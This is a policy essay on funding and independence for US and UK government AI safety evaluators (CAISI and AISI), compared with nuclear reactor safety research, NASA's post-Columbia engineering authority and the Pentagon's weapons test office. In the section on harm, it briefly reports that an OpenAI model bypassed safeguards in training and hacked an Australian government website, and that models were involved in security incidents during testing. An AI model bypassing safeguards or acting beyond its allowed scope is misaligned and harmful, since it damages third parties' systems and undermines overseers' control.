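The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill for NIST and related agencies by 32 to 28, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the administration requested. Gates and Szakal's summary gives totals for accounts and large programmes, but no figure for CAISI. If the House amount became law and NIST gave CAISI the full $28 million, the other laboratories would have to absorb the extra $3.8 million cut.

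Another NIST programme, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, did much better. The administration wanted to abolish this advice network for manufacturers, which has its own $175 million budget line. The House bill keeps the full amount, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The separate line may have helped, because members could see exactly what they would be cutting. But a separate line might do less for CAISI, a testing centre in Washington that lacks the partnership's manufacturers to speak up for it.

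The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version, a draft for committee debate, on 12 November. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported in mid-November that the chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when the committee would meet. The Senate has reason to resist the cuts. For 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, Congress rejected a proposal to cut $150 million from NIST's research and standards work.

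Congress had passed no regular appropriations bill for 2027 when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law runs until 11 December. Such laws generally continue the previous year's rate of spending, so the increase for CAISI has not arrived. Another stopgap may follow. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* includes a report that the White House has already sent Congress a list of exemptions it wants in the next one. NIST could expand CAISI in the meantime by taking money from other laboratories, but that would be hard to defend while the whole account faces a cut.

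### H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363, sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and write it into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It had not reached the full House in July, and no floor vote appears to have followed.

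Members of both parties on the committee thought $20 million was too little. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger figure. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. If the cap remains, Congress could give the centre more money than it can spend on the experts it most needs.

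H.R. 9363 would mainly protect CAISI as an institution, because the administration could not simply abolish a centre established by statute. It would do much less to protect the centre's budget, since appropriators could still provide nothing. The $20 million it authorises is also below the administration's own request. House rules let members object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorised amount. The House often waives those rules, but members might still cite the bill's figure as a reason to give the centre less than $28 million.

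### Britain, America and elsewhere

Press reports have put AISI's budget at either about six or about eight times CAISI's. Eight is right for the basic budgets. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, a rate of about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, AISI's £60 million a year is $80.5 million, about eight times CAISI's $10 million. The figure of six probably comes from dividing 60 by 10 without converting pounds to dollars.

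Other reasonable choices change the ratio much more. Using NIST's figure of $11 million for CAISI gives a ratio of 7.3. If AISI's extra £120 million covers three years, its annual budget of £100 million will be more than 13 times CAISI's $10 million, or nearly five times the $28 million requested. The budgets also cover different work, since AISI's includes grants for outside research, while NIST does most of its AI research and standards work outside CAISI. AISI's £60 million is only 1.4 times NIST's whole AI budget of $56 million. None of these ratios compares spending on tests alone.

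Figures from elsewhere are older and less complete. In September 2024 the Center for AI Policy found that Britain, the EU, Canada and Singapore had all announced more for their institutes than the United States, while Japan and France had not announced a budget. It compared totals that covered different periods, and it had to assume five years for the EU because the initial budget had no stated duration. Canada's 2024 federal budget specified both the amount and the period, C$50 million over five years for a new institute.

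| Body | Annual budget | Form of protection | Legal basis | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £60 million planned to 2029–30, plus £120 million over an unstated period | Multi-year settlement | Annual votes of Parliament; no founding statute | OPMC, previously DSIT |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Ceiling in a non-binding statement | Annual appropriation to NIST; no founding statute | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
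| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10 million on average, as announced in 2024 | Multi-year budget commitment | Annual votes of Parliament; no founding statute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| European AI Office | Initial sum with no stated duration in 2024 | Duties fixed in law, but no reserved sum | EU AI Act and a Commission decision of 2024 | European Commission |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | None announced by September 2024 | No announced budget to protect | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency |

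The European AI Office has the firmest legal position of the five. The EU's AI Act names the office and gives it a part in evaluating general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot drop the work as easily as a British minister could close AISI. But the Act does not set how many evaluators the office employs or how much computing power it can buy, and a short-staffed office could meet its legal duties with very few tests.

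## Whether safety evaluation loses when it competes with research

No rule reserves money for AISI or CAISI, so both depend on ministers, officials and legislators who also pay for research. Advocates of a ring-fence expect those people to give evaluation too little. Their argument has four premises:

1. Safety evaluation benefits many people who do not pay for it.
2. Budget holders therefore undervalue evaluation when they compare it with research.
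3. The resulting shortfall causes serious harm.
4. Reserving money corrects the shortfall better than persuading budget holders would.

### Who benefits from a test

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it does not reduce what is available to others and the supplier cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. A published safety evaluation meets both conditions. A hospital in Ohio could act on AISI's warning about Mythos Preview as easily as one in Leeds, although British taxpayers paid for the tests. No testing firm could charge everyone who benefits, so a market would supply too little of this work.

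AI developers already have reasons to test their own products, since an accident could lose them customers and lead to lawsuits. Reactor manufacturers had the same reasons in the 1960s and spent considerable sums on safety systems, but they refused to take over more of the government's research, according to Walker (1992) in *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the US nuclear regulator. They thought their designs were already safe and that the government should pay to answer questions it had raised. They also did not face the whole cost of a disaster. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, record that a 1957 law gave plant licensees and their contractors financial protection in a major accident.

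The objection that research is also a public good is harder to answer. Anyone can use a published theorem or a map of a protein, which is why governments pay for such work. So the public-good argument justifies spending public money on evaluation, but it gives no reason to expect evaluation to lose to research. To support that claim, advocates have to show that budget holders discount the benefits of evaluation more heavily than those of research.

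### Why budget holders might discount it

Safety evaluation may lose to research partly because grant reviewers reward novelty. A safety test is most useful when evaluators repeat it on each new model, because the results are then comparable, but a proposal to repeat last year's test looks dull beside a new idea. This pressure may grow in the United States. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the administration wants political appointees rather than peer reviewers to choose grants. Kratsios, the science adviser, defended the change by saying that too few proposals aimed at groundbreaking ideas. However, the preference for novelty mostly affects evaluators at universities, because AISI and CAISI get their money from departmental budgets and are not scored for originality.

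The benefits of evaluation are also hard to see because they are largely accidents that do not happen, and their value depends on a probability that nobody knows. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. At that probability, 100 reactors would cause an average of $700,000 of property damage a year. If the true chance were one in 10,000, the average would be $70 million. Around 1970, the AEC was spending about $23 million a year on safety research for such reactors. An official could have judged that budget excessive or good value, depending on which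 probability they assumed.

Research programmes also tend to have better organised support. A new reactor or supercomputer brings contracts and jobs to particular places, and the people who expect them will lobby for it, whereas each person who benefits from a safety test gains only a little and may never know it. But techUK and the 26 organisations that wrote to Congress lobbied for AI evaluation, and *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), an article in City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, called for more capacity at CAISI.

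Finally, a safety test can embarrass its funders. A minister who has promised that AI will bring growth gains little from a report that a leading British product is dangerous. Failed research can also disappoint its funders, but it rarely gives their opponents a reason to demand that an industry stop.

Someone who defends the present arrangements can accept all of this and still deny that officials undervalue evaluation. Officials may spend little on it because more would be worth little, and after a frightening accident they may even spend too much. To show that officials undervalue evaluation, advocates need evidence beyond a small budget, such as a case where informed people asked for particular tests, explained why they needed them, and did not get them.

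### Safety's share of papers and public money

Most published figures concern research papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, although one had not yet taken place in 2026. Based on a language model's reading of each title and abstract, it reports that the share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Its definition of safety covers risks from advanced systems, including misalignment, and excludes fairness, truthfulness and general reliability.

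Another count, in *Whose Safety?* (2026), finds that safety's share of accepted papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. It counts AI ethics separately, at 5% to 7% throughout. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports an older figure of about 2% from Georgetown University researchers. That figure covers papers from 2017 to 2022 in a much wider body of scholarship, and it is out of date as a description of the leading conferences.

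The field's share grew about 25-fold in seven years without ring-fenced funding, so it was not losing to other research. But very little of the growth was in evaluation. Only 55 of the 55,794 papers (0.1%) were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities. Adding the 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, raises the share to 0.6%. The largest categories were interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and alignment training, which are mitigation research. The pattern fits the novelty mechanism, but evaluators publish much of their work in reports outside conferences, which the count misses.

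Papers are a poor guide to funding, and the data on funding are even worse. SCSP (2024), an American think tank, found that federal agencies do not report AI research spending in a standard or timely way. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts non-defence federal spending on AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. CAISI's $10 million would be 0.3% of that, and the $28 million requested for 2027 would be under 1%. Other federal bodies also test AI, so these percentages understate evaluation's share of civilian spending. The comparison also leaves out defence. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) found that federal AI spending is concentrated there.

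In Britain, AISI's original four-year settlement of £240 million equals 15% of the £1.6 billion that UKRI plans to spend directly on AI over four years. The British and American percentages are not directly comparable, because the British denominator is a single funder's budget while the American one covers the whole civilian government, and because AISI also pays for research grants. But neither country has a ring-fence, so a gap this wide suggests that political choices matter more than any fixed tendency to undervalue testing.

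Some of the research that competes with safety evaluation will have its own protected funding. Kovac reports that the White House will earmark $5 billion from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies for using AI in science. Even if spread over five years, that would be about 36 times CAISI's requested budget each year. An unprotected evaluation budget would have to compete for the remaining money.

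### Milton Shaw and the breeder reactor

The Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of reactor safety research in the 1960s comes closest to the case that advocates of protected funding need. The commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. Its regulatory staff reviewed applications to build power plants, but its Division of Reactor Development and Technology, which Milton Shaw ran from late 1964, controlled the research. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024) notes that the regulators had no independent research budget, so they had to persuade Shaw if they wanted a test.

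An urgent question about light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, was whether emergency cooling would work in an accident. American power companies ordered about 100 water-cooled plants between 1965 and 1970, and the newest designs were far larger than any the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had demonstrated. If a main cooling pipe broke, the loss of water would stop the chain reaction, but radioactive decay would keep heating the fuel and could melt it unless an emergency system delivered water in time. In October 1967 an AEC task force publicly acknowledged that a melted core might break through the containment building, until then the last barrier between radioactive material and the public. Safety in the worst accident therefore depended on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested under realistic conditions in a reactor.

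The AEC already had a project that could do so. In 1963 a contractor in Idaho began a $19.4 million programme to build a small reactor, remove its cooling water and record what happened. The test, called the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), was due to run in the winter of 1968. After the concerns about containment emerged, the AEC redesigned LOFT to test emergency cooling.

Shaw's superiors cared more about the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Holl and colleagues record that the AEC gave the breeder its highest priority in November 1965. The reasons were respectable. Planners feared a uranium shortage because water-cooled reactors extracted energy from only about 1% of their uranium, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and Shaw thought water reactors had become industry's responsibility. He also objected to LOFT as first planned on engineering grounds. He believed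 good design and strict quality control would prevent a meltdown, so he saw little value in studying how one would unfold.

Money then became tight. The Johnson administration told agencies in 1967 to cut spending by 10%, and the Bureau of the Budget asked the AEC why safety research should grow when it was licensing reactors that it had judged to be safe. The bureau refused the increases the AEC wanted. Shaw responded by cutting research on water-reactor safety and spending more on breeder safety. Walker gives the figures:

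| AEC safety research | Annual spending |
|---|---|
| Water-cooled reactors, mid-1960s | More than $30 million |
| Water-cooled reactors, 1968 to 1971 | About $23 million |
| Breeder reactors, fiscal 1969 | $5.2 million |
| Breeder reactors, fiscal 1970 | $7 million |

Water reactors still received about three times as much safety money as breeders. But Shaw moved this money from one kind of safety research to another, so a ring-fence of about $30 million for "reactor safety" would not have stopped him. Congress would have had to name water-cooled reactors in the rule. Some people in Idaho suspected that he also took LOFT money for breeder development. The Idaho history confirms that officials held back funds that Congress had appropriated, but it reports the diversion only as a belief.

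The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, repeatedly asked for research on core melting and emergency cooling, and complained that budget cuts had slowed, ended or prevented many safety projects. These complaints are the best evidence in the episode that safety research was undervalued, because the committee could explain why it needed the results and had no reactors to sell. But the breeder also took priority over work other than safety research. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* blames Shaw for narrowing the civilian programme to the breeder. It was written by a former employee of a Los Alamos reactor division that the government abruptly dissolved. A powerful sponsor who favours one project can deprive almost any other work of funding, including other research.

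Lack of money does not explain all the delay at LOFT, and Walker thinks it may not have been the main cause. The contractor managed the project badly, the redesign nearly halted construction for two years, and Shaw imposed quality standards that the contractor thought unnecessary for a reactor built to suffer an accident. By early 1970 the AEC expected the main nuclear tests to begin in late 1974. A protected budget would have kept more researchers employed but would not have fixed the management or the design.

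### The failed tests and the hearings

Smaller experiments produced alarming results first. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho drained the water from an electrically heated model reactor with a core nine inches long and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed from a power reactor in important ways. Its core was a sixteenth of the usual length, and it had one cooling loop instead of the two to four in a commercial plant, so the water had fewer routes to the core. But the AEC's calculation methods had not predicted the failure, and the agency relied on those methods to judge real plants.

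Stephen Hanauer, the regulators' technical adviser, investigated in early 1971 and found that eight of the 12 researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho were about to lose their jobs. Staff had also taken apart the test model to build a better one, and there was no money to reassemble it. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and at first did not tell the congressional committee that oversaw it. The *Washington Post* reported them on its front page in May.

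Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, then asked the budget office to restore the research money it had cut. The office offered $2 million. The AEC's assistant general manager for reactors told Congress he thought the agency needed another $30 million or $40 million. In June, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the AEC issued interim rules that limited the temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident. Some plants would have to reduce their peak power by 2% to 8%.

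Even with the interim rules in place, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory privately doubted that 2,300 degrees was low enough, and in December 1971 a licensing board said it lacked the information to approve the Indian Point II plant near New York. Outside critics had already forced the AEC to retreat once that year. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) describes how the agency proposed stricter limits on routine radioactive releases after two scientists at one of its own laboratories campaigned on the issue.

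The AEC opened a national hearing on emergency cooling in January 1972, hoping to avoid fighting the same dispute plant by plant. Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which wanted the AEC to stop issuing new operating licences, cross-examined the AEC's witnesses. Specialists from the AEC's own staff and laboratories testified that the computer programs behind the rules rested on too little experimental evidence. The hearing put on the public record their doubts and the work that had not been done to resolve them. In May 1973 the AEC's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw soon resigned. The final rules, announced that December, lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees. LOFT ran its first nuclear loss-of-coolant test in December 1978, ten years late.

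### How much harm the shortfall did

The physical harm is hard to find. No American reactor suffered the large pipe break that LOFT was meant to imitate, and Walker writes that the outstanding questions about emergency cooling eventually turned out to be resolvable. The cause of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 was a small leak through a stuck valve, and the operators had reduced the flow of emergency water because they misread their instruments. The industry had complained in 1967 that AEC research concentrated on improbable accidents. More money for the same programme might have gone to studying large pipe breaks rather than the kind of small leak that occurred.

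The institutional harm is clearer. Regulators licensed plants without some of the evidence they wanted, utilities faced delays and lower permitted output, and the AEC lost much of its credibility on safety. Some of this harm came from hiding the results, which a larger budget would not have prevented. But earlier tests would have given the AEC time to correct its calculations before dozens of applications were waiting.

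For AI, too, nobody has shown that a shortage of public testing caused a particular disaster. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website after bypassing safeguards in training. It is not clear that more government evaluation would have stopped events inside companies' own testing and training. Advocates can reply that a government should not wait for a catastrophe before funding tests. That is a sound reason to spend something, but advocates have no better estimate of the probability of a catastrophe than the officials they accuse of undervaluing the risk.

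### The increases of 2026

The strongest objection to reserving money for safety evaluation is that persuading governments to fund it seems to have worked. In 2026, without a ring-fence, the US administration proposed to more than double CAISI's budget and the British government raised AISI's four-year total by half.

The American proposal seems to have come from the ordinary budget process. It appeared in NIST's slides by mid-June, before the summer's security incidents became public, and agencies usually start preparing a request more than a year before the funding would begin. The release of Mythos Preview in April may have strengthened the case for it, but came late in that process. The administration also had a reason to favor some of CAISI's work, since tests of foreign models are unlikely to embarrass the government that funds them.

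The timing of Britain's increase fits the incidents better. In the ordinary 2025 spending review, ministers gave AISI a settlement that began with a 9% cut. They announced the additional money on 24 October 2026, after months of incidents and two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The PHP flaws probably came too late to affect the sum. The earlier incidents may have affected it, but the timing doesn't prove this, because Britain also had a new Prime Minister who had warned about AI, and techUK had been lobbying. According to techUK, AISI's £120 million was part of more than £415 million for AI security, and even with ministers alarmed about AI, most of that money went to biosecurity and defences against cyberattack rather than evaluation.

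If ordinary budgeting produced the increases, some budget holders already value evaluation, and a ring-fence would mainly protect it from cuts by their successors. If incidents produced them, the funding depends on public alarm and may shrink when the alarm fades. Waiting for the next alarm is a particular problem for evaluation because good tests take years to build. The nuclear case is another reason to doubt that alarm can be relied on, because the budget office first responded to the failed cooling tests with a small fraction of what the AEC's own manager wanted.

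A funding floor set at the previous year's budget would have prevented AISI's 9% cut, but it would not have helped CAISI, whose budget was flat.

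## Independence from those who promote the technology

A larger budget for reactor safety research would still have left Milton Shaw in charge of it. Advocates of protected funding therefore also argue that evaluators may soften or withhold their findings, even without being told to, if their money comes through people who promote the technology. Staff who know that next year's budget depends on a minister with a growth target can choose tests that are unlikely to embarrass him, describe a weakness mildly, or delay a report until after a product launch.

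This is difficult to prove, because a softened report looks much like an honest report of good results. Promoters also have some reason to want the truth. Generals need to know whether their missiles work, and the AEC hurt itself more by hiding the failed cooling tests than the failures alone would have. But if the argument is right, evaluators should report fewer problems when promoters gain control over them, and past reorganisations provide some evidence on whether they do.

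### Money, management and publication

An evaluator is financially independent if those who promote the technology cannot set its budget, delay its funding or spend the money on something else. Its appointments and line management are independent if promoters cannot choose or dismiss its director, assign its staff their work or judge their performance. Its publications are independent if promoters cannot block, delay or rewrite a finding before it reaches legislators and the public.

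Ring-fencing only partly protects the evaluation budget, because the total can still be cut, and it does not directly protect the director from dismissal or the reports from editing. A director with a safe budget may find it easier to refuse an edit, but only if the person requesting it cannot dismiss him.

An evaluator can also be candid without legal independence. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview while ministers controlled its budget and leadership and could close it. Legal independence matters most when ministers stop tolerating candour, so the useful cases are those where an evaluator and its superiors wanted different things.

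### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress ended the AEC's conflict of interest by abolishing the agency. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave reactor development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Licensing and safety went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five commissioners with fixed terms, no more than three from one party. The act also created an Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research inside the NRC. Regulators who had once needed to persuade Shaw could now commission experiments with their own agency's appropriation.

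The NRC's researchers did not get their own laboratories. The test reactors stayed with the development agency, which the act required to supply research services to the NRC for payment. The delayed LOFT experiments ran under this arrangement. Over the next decade, research showed that the 1973 rules on emergency cooling had been more cautious than necessary, and in 1988 the NRC allowed operators to use more realistic calculations. The industry benefited from that change, which is some evidence that the researchers were not simply looking for bad news.

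It is hard to know how much the split helped. Dixy Lee Ray had already taken safety research away from Shaw in 1973, before the law changed. The NRC also inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of their habits. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water, the same combination that would damage Three Mile Island 18 months later. The NRC knew of the incident but did not get a warning to other operators. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island concluded in 1979 that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing and that some of the old promotional outlook had survived.

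Separating the NRC from those who promote nuclear power also did not protect its research from ordinary budget cuts. Its research budget fell by well over half between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. Fixed terms have also given commissioners less protection than they appeared to. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson about four years before his term was due to end.

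### Paying engineers from outside the shuttle programme

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing taken in orbit, but managers did not pursue them.

That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work on the shuttle, and that the same managers were responsible for the schedule, the cost and exceptions to technical requirements. Safety staff had attended the important meetings during the flight but had been passive. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. It would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.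 This went well beyond a ring-fence, because the authority would have had power over technical decisions as well as a budget.

NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to carry out independent tests and analysis for any programme. It then gave selected senior engineers personal authority over particular technical fields, under the agency's chief engineer. By 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, had replaced that system. Under the new one, authority passes from the administrator through the chief engineer and the heads of NASA's centres to engineers assigned to each programme. These engineers work alongside the programme's staff, so they are somewhat less separate from it than under the earlier system, but their funding still comes from outside its budget.

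The arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to approve the next shuttle launch because foam could still break off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, and NASA made the disagreement public. The shuttle flew safely in July, though that does not settle who was right about the risk. But both officials had objected on the record, whereas the safety staff had been passive in 2003, and the public knew who had accepted the danger. Separate funding probably helped, although after Columbia the two officials would have felt pressure to speak up no matter who paid them.

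### The Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether American weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate approved it 91 to 5.

The director has much stronger legal protection than the head of CAISI or AISI. GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Senate to confirm the director, and a President who removes one must tell Congress why. The director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, can see all the department's relevant records, and can send observers to any operational test. The director must also give Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version if the main one is classified. The President's budget must list the office's spending separately, and the Department of Defense's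 *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2024) shows that operational testing has its own appropriation account. On paper, the office has some independence of all three kinds.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days, placed the senior civilian managers on leave, and put a Navy testing official in charge.

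The size of the cut depends on the starting point. A defence official counted 94 people before the order, which makes it a cut of about half. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) and other critics in Congress compared the 30 civilians with 126 authorised civilian posts, and put the budget cut at almost 80%. The posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 before the order:

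| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 civilian posts, 49% below GAO's total and 64% below the critics' figure. Cyber assessment had nearly all its posts back, while land warfare had about a quarter.

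The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged or ended, so lack of staff does not explain the whole drop. But Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to widen that coverage. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

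No published evidence shows that Hegseth cut the office to suppress a finding. He cited cost and speed, and some duplication may have been real. But he is responsible for getting new weapons into service, and in November 2025 he said the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". An office that slows purchases by finding faults was an obvious place for him to save money, and its separate account did not prevent the cut.

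Congress responded in December 2025 by strengthening the office's claim to money. The amended statute, in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job and to provide enough for outside research support, but it specifies no sum for either. The earlier law had already provided for "sufficient professional staff", and Hegseth made the cuts anyway. The same defence act tied the office's work more closely to the buyers' aims by giving the director a new duty to make sure that testing supports the objectives of the system for buying weapons.

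The office next took all its unclassified annual reports off its public website. They were gone by 31 July 2026, and readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That is a real concern about future reports, but the old ones had been public for years and anyone could have downloaded them. Critics in Congress argue that the law requires openness. The statute does require an unclassified version without restrictions on its distribution, but it only obliges the director to send that version to Congress and does not mention a website. A legislature that wants the public to see an evaluator's findings needs to require publication explicitly.

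### Control of CAISI in 2026

CAISI has none of the test office's statutory protections. In April 2026 former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns became its director, and the White House had him removed after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. They may therefore have been targeting the company rather than responding to anything CAISI had found. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

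The restrictions on publication began in May. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the government test new models before release. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the department deleted the announcement within a week. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times, that relies on unnamed sources. CAISI continued to test models internally. Publication had not resumed in early November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

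The planned move of three senior officials to the White House, reported in October, would also make them answerable to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the science adviser. CNA reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, and that a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. Outsiders cannot easily check how the new system works. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents about voluntary testing, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

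CAISI's allocation remained at $10 million throughout. Transformer estimates that the centre had about $15 million to spend this year, including half of a two-year loan. A law reserving $10 million for the centre would not have saved Burns's job, restored any reports or changed the reporting line.

Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Nobody has published evidence that a finding was altered, though the halt would make any alteration harder to detect.

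The halt fits the theory about promoters only loosely. Cairncross had argued for giving security more weight in model evaluation, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. OpenAI, which sells models, wanted CAISI to keep its power and get more resources. Cairncross may have worried about telling attackers which models were most useful to them, or, as some of his colleagues suspected, he may have wanted more control over evaluation. Either way, the public lost the reports, and a rule designed only to keep promoters away from an evaluator's findings would not have covered Cairncross.

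### What closeness to power buys

The opposing case starts with CAISI's lack of influence inside the Commerce Department. When the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI appears to have tested the model involved, and officials briefed Fall on its capabilities. But Transformer reports that the decision came from a contest among people with access to the President, and that CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect. An independent assessment does little for public safety if nobody uses it, and staff who work for Kratsios and Cairncross might at least be present when decisions are made.

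Closeness might also bring money, though the increase requested for 2027 seems to owe more to the ordinary budget process.

Britain provides better evidence for this view. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the Prime Minister on AI. AISI received an extra £120 million after it moved to the centre of government, and its directors' warning to Burnham still became public. An evaluator can therefore be close to government leaders and still speak openly, at least under a Prime Minister who shares its concerns. The next Prime Minister could stop the institute from publishing without changing any law, and personal access to the current one may then be of little use.

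### Expertise and access at a distance

Independence can also deprive an evaluator of some of the knowledge it needs. Most people who understand the newest AI models have worked for the companies that build them, as Burns and CAISI's head of AI safety both had. A strict rule against such ties would exclude many of the best candidates. Developers also share their models voluntarily, and they may share less with an office they regard as hostile or likely to delay a release. This problem is worse for private evaluation firms, because the AI companies can limit their access or stop using them.

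Advocates of independence can reply that expertise and access do not have to come from the people who control the budget. NASA's technical authorities work inside the programmes they check but are paid from outside them. The NRC bought experiments at laboratories that belonged to the development agency, which had a legal duty to cooperate. Congress could give CAISI a right to test models before release, and the centre could hire from AI companies while keeping new recruits away from their former employers' models. That restriction would be difficult for a small team because it might exclude the team's best expert on a model from the test.

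An evaluator with a legal right to data can still lose access to it. The Pentagon's test office had a statutory right to the department's test data, but it lost access for about two months because Hegseth had stopped the contract with the company that managed the database. Cuts to the office's secure workspace also made classified work harder, according to GAO. An evaluator needs its own copy of the data and a secure place to use it, and a protected budget can pay for both.

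Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of Commerce, whose mission of economic growth may conflict with safety. H.R. 9363 would commission a study of moving it out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into a standalone agency within the department. Other proposals discussed in the House would move it to the Energy, State or Defense departments. Each has useful expertise, but none is neutral. Energy inherited the AEC's reactor development work and has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while Defense buys AI systems and has just halved its own test office. In any of these departments, CAISI's director would still need protection from dismissal and a legal duty to publish.

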